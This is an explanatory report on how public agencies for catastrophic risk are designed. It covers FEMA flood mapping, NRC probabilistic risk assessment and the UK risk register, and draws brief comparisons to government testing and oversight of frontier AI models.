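# How public agencies for catastrophic risk are designed, and what they suggest for AI oversight

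## Why governments create agencies for catastrophes

An agency for catastrophic risk is a public body that works to prevent, pay for or respond to rare, very large losses, such as those from floods, earthquakes, reactor accidents and terrorist attacks. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates federal help after disasters and runs a flood insurance programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the nearest equivalent is a testing centre in the Commerce Department. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's main point of contact with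 the government for testing, under voluntary agreements.

Most losses don't require a special government agency. Car crashes and kitchen fires are frequent and mostly independent of one another, so private insurers can price them and local fire departments can respond to them. Catastrophes disrupt this arrangement in several ways.

### Where markets and local governments fall short

Insurers survive by pooling risks. Suppose a company covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 loss. It should expect 100 claims a year, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims will usually be within about 10 of the expected 100, and money for about 125 claims will be enough in 99 years out of 100.

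Now put every house on the same floodplain. In the extreme case they all flood together: 99 quiet years on average, then a bill for $1 billion, a hundred times the average yearly loss. These are correlated losses, losses that strike many policyholders at once, and it takes surprisingly little correlation to cause trouble. With n policies, a yearly claim probability p and a correlation ρ between any two policies, the variance of the number of claims is

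np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation is about 10 claims at ρ = 0 and about 200 at ρ = 0.04. In the second case, selling more policies hardly helps, because the standard deviation grows as fast as the premium income. The insurer has to hold or borrow capital that sits unused in most years, and has to charge policyholders for it. The premium can come to several times the expected loss, and a householder may then reasonably decline to buy.

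The premium also depends on a probability that nobody knows well. A flood with a 1% yearly chance has a 74% chance of not appearing in a 30-year record, and a flood with a 0.2% yearly chance has a 94% chance of not appearing. Thirty years without a flood are therefore only weak evidence about which yearly chance is correct, even though one is five times the other.

Governments could make up for this by spending on prevention, but they have little incentive to. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US disaster spending with election returns. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, even though it estimated that a dollar of preparedness avoided about $15 of later damage. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) questions whether voters are the problem.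 In its national surveys, a large majority wanted more spent on prevention, even at the cost of higher taxes or less relief, and state and local ballot measures for prevention passed as often as other measures. The paper suggests that voters may hear less about prevention because relief follows an event that is already in the news.

Both results may be right, because election returns depend on what voters happened to know about a government's spending, while a survey presents the choice to them directly. The disagreement matters mostly for the remedy, since short-sighted voters are a reason to shield prevention budgets from elections and uninformed voters are a reason to publicise them. In either case, the official who pays for prevention gets little credit for it. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Coping with Catastrophe* (1993), a study that Congress ordered after Hurricane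 Andrew, found that emergency management also has almost no constituency inside government until something goes wrong.

Local governments also neglect hazards, even though their own residents get hurt. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, calls this the "local government paradox". It may be partly due to who pays for the damage. Kaniewski (2025), in *Future of FEMA*, told Congress that the federal government reimburses at least 75% of eligible losses to public buildings and infrastructure after a declared disaster, whatever the owners did beforehand to reduce the risk. That invites moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Kaniewski is a former FEMA deputy who now works for an insurance broker, and brokers would gain if states bought insurance instead of relying on federal aid. But FEMA made a similar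 complaint about its own programme in 2000.

Local governments also struggle with risks that cross their borders. A levee on one bank of a river can push water onto the other, and wind can carry fallout from a reactor across county and national lines. A town has no authority over its upstream neighbour and little reason to spend money protecting the one downstream. It may also be unable to cope alone after a disaster. The UN's definition of a disaster, which *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology* reproduces, includes events that exceed a community's own resources and require help from neighbouring, national or international authorities.

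National governments therefore get drawn in whether or not they planned to. The US government sent help to Portsmouth, New Hampshire, after a fire in 1803, and by 1950 it had helped after more than 100 other disasters. Congress mostly passed a separate law each time (Hogue and Bea 2006, *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization*). The Disaster Relief Act of 1950 replaced this with a general rule that federal agencies could step in once the president found that a catastrophe had overwhelmed state and local capacities. Such a law settles who pays afterwards, but the better argument for a permanent agency is that reducing losses beforehand takes people who work on it between disasters.

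### Risk, and the four phases of managing it

The field's vocabulary comes largely from the United Nations. The *Definition* of a hazard from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) covers any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. *Understanding disaster risk*, a UN reference guide from PreventionWeb, defines exposure as the presence of people, buildings and other assets where the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability is whatever makes those people and assets more likely to suffer harm, such as a weak roof or the lack of a car.

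PreventionWeb defines disaster risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The formula is hard to use for actual calculations, but it implies that a disaster needs all three. A hurricane over empty ocean, for example, is a hazard with almost nothing exposed to it. Nobody can weaken a hurricane, but a county government can reduce exposure by preventing construction on the beach, or reduce vulnerability by requiring roofs that withstand high winds.

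Emergency managers divide their work into four phases. *An Elected Officials Guide to Emergency Management* (2023), from NEMA, the association of state emergency managers, defines mitigation as work to avoid an emergency, make it less probable or lessen its effects. Preparedness means plans, training, exercises and public education. Response limits casualties and damage in the immediate aftermath, through measures such as warning, evacuation and rescue. Recovery is slower and includes loans to ruined businesses, grants to rebuild public buildings and support for people who have lost their jobs.

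The boundaries between the phases are blurry. A training handout, *The Four Phases of Emergency Management*, counts buying flood insurance as mitigation. Insurance doesn't prevent flood damage to a house, but it reduces the financial effect, which is enough under NEMA's wording. Recovery also overlaps with mitigation, because a town that rebuilds has to decide whether to build to a higher standard and who will pay the extra cost.

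### Five functions

The phases do not specify which body does the work or what powers it has. Dividing the work by task is more useful for comparing agencies.

Hazard mapping means measuring and publishing where, how often and how severely a hazard may strike. Regulation at the source covers the rules, licences and orders that make a dangerous event less likely, as when the NRC refuses a reactor a licence. Insurance spreads the cost of losses, sometimes with a public backstop, which is a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers or an industry pool can carry. Response coordination gets many separate organisations to plan and act together. This differs from response itself, and Kaniewski stresses that FEMA is not a first responder. Investigation establishes why a failure happened, to help prevent another.

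No US agency in the table below holds all five.

| Function | FEMA | NRC | NTSB | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Yes: flood maps | Partly: reviews operators' studies of hazards at reactor sites | No | By analogy only: tests what AI models can do |
| Regulation at the source | No, though it sets building and land-use conditions for flood insurance | Yes: licences, inspections, shutdown orders | No: recommendations only | No: voluntary standards and agreements |
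| Insurance | Yes: flood insurance | Partly: enforces the cover that operators must carry | No | No |
| Response coordination | Yes: a main task | Partly: requires and checks operators' emergency plans | Only assistance to victims' families | No: guidance on readiness |
| Investigation | Limited: reviews of responses and of building damage | Yes: events at sites it licenses | Yes: its main task | No |

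The centre in the CAISSI column was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its main work is capability evaluation, or testing whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Like mapping, this measures a danger before any harm occurs, but unlike a flood map, it does not give a place or a frequency. According to NIST, the centre has also issued advice on incident readiness and response during AI training and testing. Issuing such advice does not put it in charge of anyone's response.

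### How FEMA came together

FEMA got its mix of functions from a merger in 1978 and 1979. In the three decades before that, presidents had moved disaster relief and civil defence (the protection of civilians against attack) from one office to another. Truman put both under a single civil defence agency in 1953. Eisenhower brought them into the White House in 1958, and Kennedy sent most of the operational civil defence work to the Pentagon in 1961. In 1973 Nixon abolished the remaining White House office. Disaster relief went to the housing department, and plans for keeping the government running after an attack went to the General Services Administration, the government's property and purchasing agency.

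State officials then had to work out which federal office to ask for what. Roberts's *Private Choices, Public Harms* describes how many of the offices dealt with a single hazard, and how some had internal quarrels between civil defence and natural disaster staff. In February 1978 the National Governors' Association called for one federal office to take over emergency preparedness and disaster relief. Oddly, the loudest demand for a national agency came from the states and localities that stood to lose some authority to it.

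In June Carter (1978), in *Federal Emergency Management Agency Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan*, proposed merging five agencies.

| Agency | Previous home | Work it brought to FEMA |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Civil Preparedness Agency | Department of Defense | Civil defence |
| Federal Disaster Assistance Administration | Department of Housing and Urban Development | Disaster relief |
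| Federal Insurance Administration | Department of Housing and Urban Development | Flood insurance and flood-loss reduction |
| Federal Preparedness Agency | General Services Administration | Civil planning for national emergencies, stockpile policy |
| National Fire Prevention and Control Administration | Department of Commerce | Fire prevention |

Smaller duties came too, among them earthquake programmes, dam safety, the emergency broadcast system and planning for the consequences of terrorist attacks.

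Carter brought civil defence and flood insurance into FEMA for different reasons. The argument for civil defence was "dual use". Roberts notes that officials had been making it since 1948, in the belief that local agencies would take nuclear preparations more seriously if the same training and equipment also served for floods and storms. Carter applied it to warning, communications and evacuation. Flood insurance was included for its role in mitigation, because the Federal Insurance Administration also helped states and towns adopt safer land use and building standards. Carter wanted that work next to disaster relief so that one agency could compare the cost of preventing losses with the cost of paying for them.

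So the two programmes had little direct connection to each other, though both had some connection to relief. A participant from FEMA's early days told the National Academy of Public Administration that the planners thought the programmes were related "not at their cores, but at their margins". For example, relief workers who found that houses had failed in high wind could tell the people writing model building codes.

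The way Carter merged the programmes made that hope harder to fulfil. He used a special procedure under which a reorganisation plan took effect unless either chamber of Congress voted it down. This let the White House avoid a fight with the defenders of every programme, but each programme arrived whole, with its own statutes and political appointees. One person involved compared the merger to making a cake with the milk still in the bottle and the eggs still in the carton. *Executive Order 12127* (Carter, 1979) put the plan into effect on 31 March, and a second order in July transferred civil defence and disaster relief to the new agency.

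The states did get their single point of contact, but there is less evidence of the integration. Fourteen years later, the Academy's panel concluded that FEMA had achieved few of its original goals. FEMA stayed independent until 2003, when it became part of the Department of Homeland Security under a law that the Congressional Research Service's *HSA@20 Episode Companion* (2023) summarises.

### Hazards that have an operator

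FEMA's box for regulation at the source is empty in the table because most of its work concerns natural hazards, such as hurricanes, which regulation can't prevent. UNDRR classifies hazards as technological when they arise from industrial conditions, dangerous procedures, infrastructure failures or particular human activities. Its examples include nuclear radiation, dam failures and factory explosions. Nearly all of these involve an operator whom a government can regulate or stop and whom injured people can sue. An agency for natural hazards has to work mainly on exposure and vulnerability, while the NRC can work on the hazard itself by refusing to let a badly designed plant run.

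Natural and technological hazards can overlap. An earthquake can break a dam, and UNDRR has a separate term, "socionatural", for hazards that combine natural and human causes. Still, the distinction strongly affects which tools an agency can use. Frontier AI falls on the technological side, because a developer decides whether to train a model and whether to release it.

That holds less well once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run it. The Chinese company Z.ai did this with its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, and NIST reports that the American centre has since assessed it. The US government can test such a model, but it has no authority over a developer in China, and even a willing developer could not recall copies already downloaded. For those copies, the government can only warn people and strengthen likely targets, much as it would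 for a flood.

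## How agencies map floods and reactor accidents

FEMA and the NRC both estimate how likely disasters are, but from different evidence. Floods are common enough that FEMA's engineers can extrapolate from records of past floods to ones larger than any on record. Reactor accidents are too rare for that, so the nuclear industry and the NRC calculate their likelihood from the failure rates of pumps, valves, generators and operators.

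### From river records to a line on a map

The flood maps exist because of flood insurance. Under a 1968 law, people can buy federal flood insurance only if their town or county joins the programme, adopts FEMA's maps and enforces minimum building rules. More than 22,500 communities had joined by April 2021, according to *FEMA Flood Maps* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress.

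FEMA begins a map by meeting state and local officials to review what they already know about a watershed, such as its past floods, new construction and population. If they decide the area needs a study, engineers estimate how much water a severe flood would bring. Where a river has a gauge, they fit a probability curve to the highest flow of each year. The curve gives the flow that has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year, called the "base flood" but better known as the 100-year flood. Where a river has no gauge, engineers estimate this flow from rainfall or from similar rivers.

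Engineers usually have to extrapolate to estimate the 1% flow. Suppose a river's yearly peak flows follow a lognormal curve with a median of 10,000 cubic feet per second and a standard deviation of 0.25 in base-10 logarithms. The 1% flow is 10^(4 + 2.326 × 0.25), or about 38,000. But if the engineers have only 50 years of readings, sampling error alone leaves a 90% confidence range from about 29,000 to 49,000.

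Next, the engineers put the chosen flow into a hydraulic model of the channel, its bridges and its banks, which calculates the height of the water at each point along the river. They compare those heights with elevation data, and any ground below the water surface goes into the flood zone, which FEMA calls the Special Flood Hazard Area. On land that rises one foot in 500, a one-foot error in elevation moves the edge of the zone by 500 feet. Since 2016 FEMA has required new maps to use lidar, which measures ground elevation with laser pulses from an aircraft. GAO found that 49% of mapped miles had lidar data by the end of fiscal 2020.

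FEMA then publishes a preliminary map, presents it at public meetings and opens a 90-day appeal period. Objectors have to submit data showing that the map is scientifically or technically wrong. Once FEMA has settled the appeals, it sends the community a final letter, and the community has six months to bring its building ordinance into line with the new map. The whole process takes about seven years on average.

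FEMA must assess every five years whether its flood maps need updating, and an owner can ask it to remove a single building from the flood zone. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Flooding and Floodplain Management*, the building qualifies if the lowest ground next to it is at or above the height of the base flood, and the owner usually needs a surveyor's measurements to prove this.

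### What the line does in law

Inside the zone, all new development needs a permit. Nobody may build in the floodway, the strip that has to carry the moving water, if building there would raise flood heights. New buildings must have their lowest floor at or above the base flood's height. Older buildings have to meet the standard only when the owner substantially improves them or when damage reaches half the property's value. The community assesses the damage. GAO reported in 2020 that FEMA generally did not collect the results, so FEMA had little idea whether communities were applying the rule. FEMA estimates that its building standards have prevented more than $100 billion of damage over 40 years.

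The line also determines who has to buy insurance. Since 1973 federal law has required it for many properties in the zone, including those with federally backed mortgages. (It no longer determines the price, which FEMA now sets by other means.)

A 1% yearly chance can sound negligible to a homebuyer. Over a 30-year mortgage, however, the chance of at least one such flood is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

A house just outside the line, with a 0.9% chance of flooding each year, has a 24% chance of flooding over 30 years, and its owner has no duty to insure or elevate it. A low-lying house well inside the line might have a 5% chance each year, or 79% over 30 years, yet the law puts it in the same category as a house with a 1% yearly chance.

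FEMA officials told GAO that this in-or-out boundary makes it harder to get people outside the zone to protect themselves. ABC News' *FEMA flood maps cause 'misunderstanding' among some homeowners, leaving millions without insurance* (2026) describes a street near Asheville, North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene flooded 24 homes to the gutters in 2024. Only one household had flood insurance. Liz Barker, who lived there, outside the zone, had looked into buying a policy after an earlier flood but decided that it cost too much for what seemed a small risk. The map was therefore only part of the reason she was uninsured, though she would have had to buy a policy if insurance had been required.

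### How accurate the maps are

GAO's *How Can FEMA and Flood Insurance Keep Up with Rising Flood Risks?* reports that about 15% of FEMA's flood maps were more than 15 years old in 2021. The share of mapped miles meeting FEMA's own quality standard rose from about 50% in 2012 to 80% in 2020, but that share includes miles for which FEMA has paid for new engineering and not yet issued even a preliminary map.

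The best-known criticism of the maps is that so much flooding happens outside the high-risk zone. A FEMA official told Congress in 2020 that over 40% of insurance claims from 2017 to 2019 came from outside the zone or from unmapped areas. GAO found that the share from outside the zone averaged 31% from 2000 to 2020. Claims data exclude uninsured houses, which are more common where insurance isn't required, so counts of flooded buildings are more informative. *Trump Dissolves Flood Mapping Panel*, by the conservation advocacy group NCLCV, cites University of North Carolina research that found nearly 43% of the buildings that flooded in the state between 1996 and 2020 were outside the mapped high-risk areas.

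These figures are good evidence that the line is a poor guide to who needs insurance, but weaker evidence that FEMA drew it in the wrong place, because even a perfect map would leave many floods outside the line. Suppose a million houses inside it have an average yearly chance of flooding of 2%, and ten million outside have 0.1%. In an average year, 20,000 houses flood inside and 10,000 outside, so a third of the flooded houses are outside a line that is exactly right.

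Independent flood models test FEMA's maps more directly. In 2018, researchers from the University of Bristol and the Nature Conservancy estimated that 41 million Americans were exposed to a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year, compared with FEMA's estimate of 13 million (The Habitat Group, *Report Finds FEMA Underestimates Flood Risk*, 2018). The higher estimate is 13.3% of the population, and that share may rise to 16.8% by 2100 as people and housing move (Bond Case Briefs, *New Report Says FEMA Badly Underestimates Flood Risk*, 2018).

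First Street, then a non-profit and now a commercial risk modeller, reached a similar conclusion in 2020. It counted 14.6 million properties at substantial risk, about 5.9 million more than FEMA's zones contained, partly because its model included recent increases in rainfall. FEMA replied, in GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *FEMA Explores Automation, AI to Update Flood Risk Maps*, that overstating a hazard also has costs, such as unnecessary construction expenses. National models have to estimate most channels and drains from general data, so their national totals are more believable than their results for a single house. Still, both estimates are higher than FEMA's, and Bristol's is three times as high.

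Part of the gap exists because FEMA's maps are incomplete. They cover about 98% of the population, leaving out more than six million people, and even in a mapped town, the smaller creeks may not have been modelled. Associated Press' *No maps, no insurance* (2026) reports on property owners at Black Lake, Michigan, which flooded in spring 2026. One couple had tried to buy flood insurance 14 years earlier and learned that they couldn't. Another owner had heard when buying a cabin that it was not in a flood zone.

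The maps also leave out floods from heavy rain, which can happen far from any river. In 2012 Congress told FEMA to include relevant data on future sea levels, rainfall and hurricanes. In 2021 GAO found that the maps reflected neither heavy rainfall nor the best available climate science.

Even for the rivers that FEMA does map, it bases the line on a middle estimate, which in the example above is a flow of 38,000. The Technical Mapping Advisory Council, a panel of experts that Congress created in 2012, wrote in 2023 that this approach "underestimates the 1% annual chance flood 50% of the time". A middle estimate is supposed to be too low about half the time, but an underestimate leaves people in houses that are too low, while an overestimate costs some of them extra premiums and concrete. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *TMAC Recommends Big Changes for How Special Flood Hazard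 Area is Defined* describes the panel's remedy, in which FEMA would draw the insurance zone at the 95% confidence limit (a flow of about 49,000 in the example) and draw a separate zone for building rules based on future conditions.

Any such change would meet local resistance, because a larger zone means more people paying for insurance and elevated floors. Owners who might get out of the zone already have a reason to pay for a survey, while hardly anyone pays to be put in. New York City appealed against a 2015 update and was left with maps roughly 20 years old, according to Katie Couric Media's *FEMA's Flood Maps Often Miss Dangerous Flash Flood Risks, Leaving Homeowners Unprepared*. The old map stays in force during a dispute, so an objector can gain from the delay alone. The appeal doesn't prove that politics moved a boundary, though, since appeals have to rest on technical grounds and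 a city may well be right.

### The mapping programme in 2026

The programme has since lost people and money. In January 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the advisory council along with the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. By August FEMA had lost at least a quarter of its staff, and current and former employees said it had ordered work on future climate risks to stop, according to NOTUS's *How Trump Has Stymied Progress on America's Outdated Flood Maps*.

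FEMA relies on contractors and state partners for most of the mapping. ASFPM's *NFIP Code Blue* reported in March 2026 that regional mapping contracts were still unsigned when the fiscal year began in October 2025, and that FEMA had let the programme's project management contract lapse. The association's members depend on this money, so they have an interest in drawing attention to such problems, but FEMA's own notices also show that the programme is only finishing old work. In June 2026 FEMA announced that no new mapping studies would start that fiscal year. In an August bulletin, it offered mapping partners $41 million, with priority for completing more than 1,000 existing projects. At the average pace, a community whose study starts in late 2026 would get its new map around 2033.

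### Calculating an accident from its parts

The reactor equivalent of the flood map is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke et al., 2016), a guide by NRC staff, defines PRA by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

Analysts start with an event, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power, and estimate how often it happens. They then draw an event tree, which splits at each safety system that has to respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Some paths end in a safe shutdown, and others end in core damage, meaning fuel damage severe enough to threaten public health if the radioactive material escaped.

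To get the probability at each split, analysts draw a fault tree, which breaks a system's failure down into failures of its parts. A pump may fail because its motor burns out, a valve sticks or someone left a switch off. Plants have thousands of such parts, so analysts take their failure rates from operating experience. They multiply along each path and, as the NRC describes, add up all the paths that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency. In a fuller assessment, they also estimate how much radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm.

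Here is a very small example. All the numbers are illustrative, and a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

| Starting event | How often | What else has to fail | Core damage per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | 0.05 a year | Both diesel generators (0.02 × 0.02) and the effort to restore power in time (0.1) | 2 |
| Small pipe break | 0.001 a year | Emergency cooling pumps (0.001) | 1 |
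| Total | | | 3 |

The weak point is the 0.02 × 0.02, which is correct only if the generators fail independently. Two identical machines with the same fuel supply and maintenance crew may not. Suppose that 5% of generator failures have a cause that disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The chance of losing both then rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0014, and the first row goes from 2 to about 7. This is much the same problem as the correlated losses that ruin an insurer, because the calculation treats back-ups as independent when they aren't.

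### The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), mostly avoided probabilities. It required designers to protect plants against a list of "credible" accidents, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), an NRC history, describes the AEC's attempts to go further. A 1957 study found alarming consequences for a worst-case accident, but some of the experts consulted refused to estimate its probability. In the 1960s a contractor estimated that a catastrophe would occur once in 10⁸ to 10¹⁶ years. The longer interval is about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC recognised that the contractor had not dealt adequately with common causes, and it never published the report.

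In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it. The AEC refused but promised a new study. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study from 1972 with a team of more than 50 people, who analysed two plants in detail. The NRC published the final report in October 1975.

The study found that core damage was more likely than most engineers had thought, but that its consequences would usually be smaller. Designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, in which the pressure drops quickly and high-volume pumps can refill the reactor. The study found that small breaks mattered more, because they leave the pressure high, so different pumps have to work and operators have to understand what is happening. It also drew attention to human error and to the loss of all electric power at a plant, which the NRC did not regulate until 1988.

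The study's executive summary compared reactor accidents with plane crashes and hurricanes, and the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker twice. After a complaint from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group endorsed the method and much of the analysis, but concluded that the study had understated its uncertainties and been too optimistic about evacuations. The study had also dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error, and covered only plants running at full power. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

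### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying one of the cooling systems at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. An unauthorised maintenance procedure kept the auxiliary pumps from taking over. A relief valve then stuck open and drained cooling water, while the control panel indicated that it was closed. Operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps they needed. The core partly melted, though very little radioactivity reached the public.

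In effect this was a small pipe break, the kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had ranked as a higher priority than before. The team had not foreseen the particular sequence or studied that reactor design. Their study pointed to the right kind of accident, which the older approach had not done, but it could not have warned the operators about that valve.

When an earthquake struck Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, its emergency power came on as planned. The backups were separate machines, but they all stood within reach of the tsunami that followed. It knocked out emergency power and vital cooling systems, and three reactor cores melted.

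The illustrative plant shows how much one such omission can matter. Its total was about 8 per million reactor-years with common-cause failures included. A once-in-10,000-years flood that cut the grid connection and disabled both generators, leaving only an even chance of restoring power in time, would add another 50 per million.

Critics complained that PRAs had not predicted Fukushima. Siu and colleagues answer that a PRA is a list of possible accidents and their likelihoods, not a prediction, and that analysts may leave a scenario out because they think it unimportant or don't know about it. The NRC had already examined accidents set off by earthquakes and floods in a 1990 study of five American plants. This is a fair defence of the method, but the risk estimate for any particular plant will still be too low by an unknown amount if analysts have left something out.

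Probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) of reactors have repeatedly left things out. Detailed models of fire came only after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables. Around 1990 a French study found that reactors could be nearly as dangerous when shut down as at full power, a case that most earlier assessments had ignored. In an early critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry's safety record, objected that the assessments covered only the reactor core and ignored the used fuel stored in pools nearby. It also objected that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required owners to do the calculations but set no minimum standards for the calculations. In 2004 the NRC met part of the second objection with a guide to judging whether a PRA is technically adequate.

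### Counting accidents instead

Other critics proposed skipping the trees and dividing the number of accidents by the years of operation. Siu and colleagues review several such estimates. For one of them, Thomas Cochran counted six core damage accidents in 15,400 reactor-years worldwide, or about 400 per million reactor-years. Recent PRAs for American plants give between 4 and 100 per million, with a median of about 50. If Cochran's count is right, the typical PRA underestimates the accident rate by a factor of about eight.

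The NRC authors reply that the count treats reactors from all countries and decades as interchangeable, although designs differ and plants have improved after each accident. Cochran's figure also counts Fukushima's three meltdowns as independent events, though one tsunami caused them all. Counting them as one event lowers the estimate to about 260 per million.

American experience alone can't settle the dispute. At 50 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, the 3,840 American reactor-years in the paper's count should have produced 0.19 accidents, which means a 17% chance of one or more. The one that occurred, at Three Mile Island, is therefore only mildly surprising. The worldwide record is harder to square with the low figure. The same rate implies 0.77 accidents in 15,400 reactor-years, and the chance of four or more separate ones is below 1%. So the American estimates clearly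 don't describe the world's reactors over the industry's whole history. The NRC says only that they describe today's American plants, which may be true but is very hard to check, because with about 95 reactors, a rate of 50 per million means one core damage accident in roughly 200 years.

For this reason the NRC is wary of relying on the total and treats PRA results as one input among several. It often looks at how much a proposed change would raise the core damage frequency at a given plant. Many of the errors are the same before and after the change, so they largely cancel out. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* describes how the agency also uses PRA to grade safety problems that inspectors find, so it can learn from them in the long gaps between accidents.

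### What each method needs

The two methods overlap, since flood engineers also use physical models of rivers and reactor analysts also use historical records to estimate how often pipes break. The main errors in flood maps come from records that are too short or that no longer resemble the future, because the climate has changed or someone has paved the fields upstream. In a probabilistic risk assessment, the main errors come from missing a scenario or treating linked failures as independent. Errors in flood maps also come to light sooner, because some American rivers flood every year.

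The agencies also treat uncertainty differently. Siu and colleagues give the example of an analyst who is 90% sure that a plant's core damage frequency lies between 1 and 100 per million reactor-years. The median is 10, but NRC guidance uses the mean, which is 27 because the high values pull it up. A less certain analyst with the same median would report a higher mean. By contrast, a shorter river record widens the range of plausible floods but, on average, doesn't move FEMA's line.

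FEMA's method suits hazards with a long record and fairly stable causes. The NRC's method suits systems whose parts have known failure rates and for which engineers can list the ways the system could fail. Frontier AI does not fit either description well.

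## Assessing hazards with little or no record, including AI

Governments still have to plan for hazards that nobody can count or calculate reliably. They mostly rely on expert judgement, and use fixed scales and outside reviewers to keep it consistent. The UK does this for a long list of national dangers, and in 2022 the US Congress ordered a similar assessment of global catastrophes. For AI, governments can also gather evidence by testing the models themselves.

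### How the UK's risk register works

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, from July 2026, covers 95 risks, from heatwaves to terrorist attacks.

The UK government assigns each risk to a department, which writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or the next two years for malicious acts. The period for malicious acts is shorter because threats from people can change faster.

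For a storm or an industrial accident, the department can use records and models. For attacks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, analysts weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of likely targets, then turn the result into a percentage.

The department then converts the percentage into a score. A chance below 0.2% scores 1, and scores of 2 to 5 cover 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and over 25%. The department also scores the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, economic damage and disruption to essential services, which produce a single impact score from 1 to 5. Outside experts then challenge the results in panels with independent chairs, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

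The table shows two of the resulting entries. The pandemic figures are from the guide, and the cyberattack figures are from Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The last column converts each likelihood into a yearly chance, assuming the chance is the same every year.

| Scenario | Period | Likelihood | Impact | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
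| Pandemic from an unknown pathogen, with up to half the population falling ill | 5 years | 5–25% (score 4) | Catastrophic (5) | 1.0–5.6% |
| Cyberattack on data centres | 2 years | 5–25% (score 4) | Moderate (3): up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds | 2.5–13.4% |

Both scenarios score 4 for likelihood, but the cyberattack is about two and a half times as likely as the other in any given year. The wording can also mislead. The guide labels the 5–25% band "High", while Infosecurity Magazine calls it "highly unlikely". Both descriptions are defensible, because a 10% chance is high for a national disaster but low for most other events.

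### Weaknesses of the grid

The register plots the two scores on a five-by-five grid, which is easy to read but loses a lot of information. Two risks in the same likelihood band can differ fivefold in probability, and risks in the top impact band can differ even more in impact because that band has no upper limit. Suppose one disaster has a 10% chance of killing 5,000 people and another has a 0.5% chance of killing 10 million. Both score 5 for impact, and the first scores higher for likelihood, so it looks more serious. But its expected death toll is 500, compared with 50,000 for the second.

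In the 2026 grid, the pandemic is in the same cell as a failure of the drinking water supply, although the two disasters are unlikely to be equally severe.

The 2023 edition had a further problem with secret risks. The Cabinet Office grouped the most sensitive ones and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores. If a group contained one frequent, minor risk and one rare, catastrophic risk, it would appear in the middle of the grid, where neither risk belongs.

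Uncertainty is also hard to show on the grid. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government puts the likelihood of a major digital outage anywhere from 1% to over 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. Those ranges cover nine of the grid's 25 cells. They probably reflect fairly what the government knows, but they do little to help a planner rank the outage against other risks.

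How much this matters depends on what the register is for. The Cabinet Office describes it as a basis for planning for consequences that many risks share. A hospital needs backup power whether a storm or a hacker has cut the supply, and the exact likelihood of either hardly affects which generator it should choose. The grid is much less suitable for deciding how to divide prevention spending among hazards.

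Choosing the wrong scenario can do more damage than scoring one incorrectly. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that before Covid-19, the UK's worst-case pandemic scenario was based on influenza. It has since widened its planning to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. Early reactor assessments failed in much the same way when they left out fires and floods. Reviewers who check the numbers for one scenario may not notice that another is missing.

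### AI as a chronic risk

The register scores "acute" risks, distinct events that need an emergency response. It treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually does damage, like climate change. The UK government's separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 chronic risks, including AI, and gives none of them a probability. It says probabilistic methods work less well for systemic, lasting problems. Officials reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another.

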